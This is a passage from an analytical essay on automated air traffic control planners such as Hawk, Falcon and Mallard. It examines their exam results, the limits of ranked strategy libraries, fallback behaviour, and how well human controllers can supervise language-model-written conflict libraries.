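With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives a correlation of 0.58. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of about this size means that two instructors would put a pair of runs in the same order about seven times in ten, well above the five in ten expected by chance. The instructors were as consistent about programs as about people, but a small difference between two programs is weak evidence that one is better.

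### Good technique without assured safety

Hawk, which follows expert rules, and Falcon, the optimiser, took the exam in January 2025. Hawk's developers then revised it, and it took the exam again in August. Carvell and colleagues report these final grades:

| Program and exam | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
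| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The assessor's comments helped Hawk's developers improve it. In January, Hawk missed three agreed exit levels, one by enough to affect two other sectors. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level. The assessor had also complained that Hawk's plans were short-term, so the developers made it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

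Even in January, instructors gave Hawk higher marks than Falcon for controlling. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to its solutions coming from experts, which made its technique more recognisable. But Hawk was still not safe enough. According to an undated comment on one of its 90-minute exams, Hawk kept aircraft separated throughout but issued one unsafe clearance and six times failed to ensure that they would stay apart without further instructions. A controller who judged Hawk's clearances by whether they looked like normal controlling could easily have approved some of the faulty ones.

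Mallard would simulate a loss of radio contact before accepting any plan, which is meant to fix this weakness. It may therefore do much better than Hawk on safety. If it does, the improvement will come mainly from the simulations, because Hawk already had expert tactics.

We can't tell from the grades how much restricting a program to expert tactics hurts its performance. Falcon, which had no such restriction, also failed on safety, and it differs from Hawk in too many other ways for us to isolate the effect. Falcon may also have been held back by limited processing power. Richard Cannon of NATS says in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, an association of air traffic providers, that the team had to limit how far ahead one program planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The program then struggled with long-term planning and failed, which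 Cannon blames on processing power, not the design. He doesn't name the program, but it was probably Falcon, since Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance. Mallard could have the same problem, because it has to simulate the sector for every plan it considers.

### Results still to come

Mallard had not taken the exam when Kent and colleagues described the program in January 2026, and no grades for it appear to have been published by early December. Pepper and colleagues count five mature programs developed with the simulator, but the two rounds of exams in 2025 and the November 2026 study of transparency by Procter and colleagues covered only Hawk and Falcon.

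When Mallard's grades arrive, they may be hard to compare with Hawk's. Kent and colleagues have laid lanes over a training sector for Mallard, whereas Hawk had to use headings. They also list interpretability, in place of controlling, among the four competencies the exam will assess. Carvell and colleagues' version of the exam doesn't grade interpretability, and it excludes standard phraseology, which Kent and colleagues include in their definition of interpretability. Unless the examiners add a test of interpretability, Mallard could pass without any evidence that operators can check its reasons.

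The project also planned a trial with live data for 2026. Karp and Iannotta explain in the magazine *Aerospace America* that a program would receive the same real-time information as controllers at the London control centre and send instructions to simulated copies of their aircraft. Data would flow only one way, so the program could not affect real flights. Researchers would then compare its performance with the controllers'. In a preparatory trial, a program controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers handled the sector above and commented on its work.

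The researchers had not decided which program to use. Mallard would be an awkward choice for any sector that doesn't yet have lanes. The August 2026 article describes the project's progress but doesn't mention a live trial, and there seems to be no published result. A live trial would show how well a program handles real winds and pilots, but not whether controllers catch its mistakes, because they would not be supervising it.

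### Tactics that are not on the list

Kent and colleagues acknowledge that Mallard cannot invent a new kind of manoeuvre. Hawk's January exam shows how this might matter. When one aircraft was much too high to leave at its agreed level, the assessor criticised Hawk for not making it orbit, or circle while losing height. None of the five strategies Kent and colleagues name is an orbit. Unless it is among the additional strategies they don't name, Mallard will never propose one, even when it seems obvious to the controller.

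Another limit is that Mallard resolves conflicts one pair of aircraft at a time. Three aircraft converging on the same point make three pairs, and an experienced controller might see at once that slowing one aircraft would solve the whole problem. Mallard's approach often works, but Kent and colleagues accept that it may not be able to handle dense clusters of aircraft.

Mallard also depends on its simulator. Pepper and colleagues compared its predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s with a week of real flights. The predicted rate of descent was wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. Over two minutes, an error of 566 feet per minute would put an aircraft 1,132 feet from its predicted height, more than the vertical minimum. Descents are the hardest phase to predict, though, and Mallard is meant to allow for errors by simulating each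 plan with different aircraft performance. Any planner that relies on simulation has this problem, and a readable trace doesn't solve it, because an entry such as "A and B, minute 13" looks the same whether the prediction behind it is good or bad.

Mallard's designers assume that pilots comply with clearances and that the lanes remain usable. They would not use Mallard in its present form when severe weather forces aircraft off their routes, and control would return to people or pass to other tools. The controller could therefore have to take over the whole sector just as it became difficult to manage.

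### When the search fails

If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the two conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller. Kent and colleagues describe this as a simple safety buffer that keeps human supervisors in charge. The fallback doesn't account for fuel economy or any agreement with the next sector, so the controller may have to telephone a colleague to renegotiate while looking for a better plan.

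The fallback may not be safe either. Suppose aircraft E and F will meet at flight level 350, and the nearest unoccupied levels are 310 and 390. To reach 310, E must descend through 340, 330 and 320, which are all occupied. Mallard has a strategy for exchanging levels because passing through occupied levels is dangerous without sideways separation. But the printed algorithm returns the fallback without simulating it, and Kent and colleagues do not explain how Mallard would check the levels in between. They say the fallback approximates a reasonable response to failure, so a finished version might well add this check.

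The algorithm also uses the fallback however much time is left. If four easy conflicts over the next hour used up its three fixes, Mallard would change two aircraft's levels immediately, even if the first conflict were 20 minutes away. A controller who received the alert might assume that the traffic was unusually dangerous when the planner had only reached an arbitrary limit.

Mallard also provides the least explanation when its search fails. For an ordinary plan, the trace links each conflict to a strategy the controller knows. After a failed search, Mallard has undone every strategy it tried, so there is no successful one to record. The controller can see which aircraft are in conflict and that the planner recommends different levels for them, but can't see why a lane change or a descent by one of them would have been insufficient. With five strategies per conflict, there could be 156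 unsafe plans behind the alert, and nobody can read through those while two aircraft are changing level.

Mallard's familiar tactics therefore help the controller least in the traffic that is hardest to understand. When the search fails, the controller has to find a plan that the planner could not, with little information about what the planner has already ruled out.

### The trouble with a longer list

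The obvious remedy is to add strategies, as Kent and colleagues intend to do. But a longer list takes more effort to learn and to search. If all 36 conflict classes had lists of the same length and the limit stayed at three fixes, the totals would be:

| Strategies in each list | List positions to learn | Most plans simulated in one search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 156 |
| 10 | 360 | 1,111 |
| 20 | 720 | 8,421 |

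Ten strategies would already exceed the seven or so items that Rudin suggests people can keep in mind. Designers could keep the list short by grouping variants under one name. For example, "level change (descent)" could cover six variants, a descent of one, two or three levels by either aircraft. The controller would have only one name to remember, but would learn less from it.

New strategies can also change decisions that the library already handled well. Suppose aircraft A and B are again going to meet head-on, but this time moving them into separate lanes creates a conflict with C that no strategy can solve. Mallard abandons the lane change and descends B, which is a good plan. The designers then add a new strategy at the bottom of the list that happens to be able to move C out of the way. Mallard now keeps the lane change and moves C as well, so it never tries descending B.

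The planner now moves three aircraft instead of one, although the lane change and the descent are still ranked in the same order. A controller who had learned to expect the descent would be surprised, and comparing the old and new rankings would not explain the switch. Designers would need to rerun old scenarios after adding any strategy, even one ranked last. Raising the limit on fixes could cause the same kind of switch.

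### When a language model writes the library

If experts can't foresee every situation, a program could add entries from its own experience. Andriuškevičius and Sun, in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), tested this with language models that controlled simulated aircraft. The models could request information about the traffic, issue commands and search an "experience library" of previously resolved conflicts.

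After each conflict, a language model wrote a new entry. It described the conflict and labeled each command "do" if it had eliminated at least one conflicting pair and "don't" if it hadn't. It replaced exact values with relative ones, so that a command to descend to 18,000 feet became "decrease altitude by 2,000 feet". It then added a reason for each label and removed the aircraft's names. When a similar conflict came up, the program retrieved the entry with the closest description.

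The test used 120 scenarios with two, three or four aircraft that would collide without prompt action. Andriuškevičius and Sun compared two models, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 70B. They ran each model both alone and as a team in which one copy planned, another issued the commands and a third checked the result.

| Model and arrangement | Solved without library | Solved with library |
|---|---|---|
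| GPT-4o alone | 112 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| GPT-4o team | 116 of 120 | 116 of 120 |
| Llama 3 70B alone | 62 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| Llama 3 70B team | 115 of 120 | 115 of 120 |

The library helped both models when they worked alone, but made no difference to the teams' totals. The gains may also overstate how much it would help in new traffic. Its 110 entries apparently came from the same 120 scenarios, so a model could often have looked up a conflict that GPT-4o had already solved. Changes to the instructions later fixed most of the remaining failures, but Andriuškevičius and Sun reran only the failed scenarios, so the changes may have caused new failures elsewhere. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these success rates are out of date, but the questions about who writes the library still apply.

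Operators can read these entries, which use ordinary instructions such as climbs and turns. But while operators know from experience when Mallard's strategies work, they would have no such experience with a machine's entries. Reviewing all 110 entries at ten minutes each would take more than 18 hours, and the library would grow with every conflict.

The reasons in the entries are also explanations that a language model writes after the fact, and the sorting rule can mislead it. If turning one aircraft does not end a conflict but makes room for a descent that does, the turn goes into the library as a "don't", with a plausible explanation of why it was no use. Llama's summaries were often inaccurate, and Andriuškevičius and Sun kept only the entries that GPT-4o had written.

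This library also has no order of preference for operators to learn. The program finds the closest entry by comparing lists of 3,072 numbers that represent the wording of each description. A controller could read the retrieved entry but could not usefully check why the program had retrieved it. The model might then ignore the entry or follow it too closely. Despite an instruction to use its own judgement, Llama sometimes copied old solutions into conflicts they didn't suit, which created new conflicts.

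Written reasoning exposed some mistakes. In one failed scenario, Llama claimed that 500 feet of vertical separation was more than the required 2,000. Any controller who read that would reject the plan. But Andriuškevičius and Sun did not have controllers check the models' explanations. The models' success rates are evidence that they can resolve conflicts, but don't measure whether operators can supervise them.

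A safer arrangement would let a program propose new strategies and have experts decide which to accept, what to call them and where to rank them. Controllers could then train on each one before the planner used it in live traffic. This would lose much of the speed of automatic learning, but controllers would still know the strategies in the library, which is the reason for having one.

### A limit that operators can see

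Supporters of ranked libraries can reply that a visible limit is useful. When Mallard runs out of strategies, it can report that nothing on its list worked, and the controller knows to take over. Other planners can also report failure. The TU Delft planner, which searches a map of safe options, can detect when it has found no safe path. But a failed search through a short list of known tactics is more useful to a controller, who can then try something that isn't on the list, such as an orbit.

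Controllers can learn to work with a tool that has known weaknesses. One controller quoted in the August 2026 article recalled being nervous when an automatic conflict alert first arrived, then gaining confidence by learning the few situations in which it was wrong. If Mallard's fallback always appeared in the same kinds of traffic, controllers could learn to step in earlier, and its designers would know which strategies to add. But too many failures could turn controllers against the tool. A controller in Procter and colleagues' study described becoming steadily more negative about a program that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

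The limit is useful only if the alert specifies what kind of failure occurred. "Nothing on the list worked" could mean that every strategy led to a conflict, that the search reached three fixes, or that the only plans it found were unsafe if the radio failed. The controller might respond to the first by trying an unlisted manoeuvre, to the second by dealing with the conflicts one at a time, and to the third by accepting one of the plans temporarily and watching it closely.

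Mallard could also look for an obstacle the failed plans share. If aircraft D were in a conflict in 110 of the 125 plans with three fixes, the alert could read, "No safe plan within three fixes. Most plans conflict with D." The controller could then consider moving D first, which Mallard may never have tried because D was not in the earliest conflict. Alerts like this would not, however, warn the controller about a plan that was safe but needlessly complicated.
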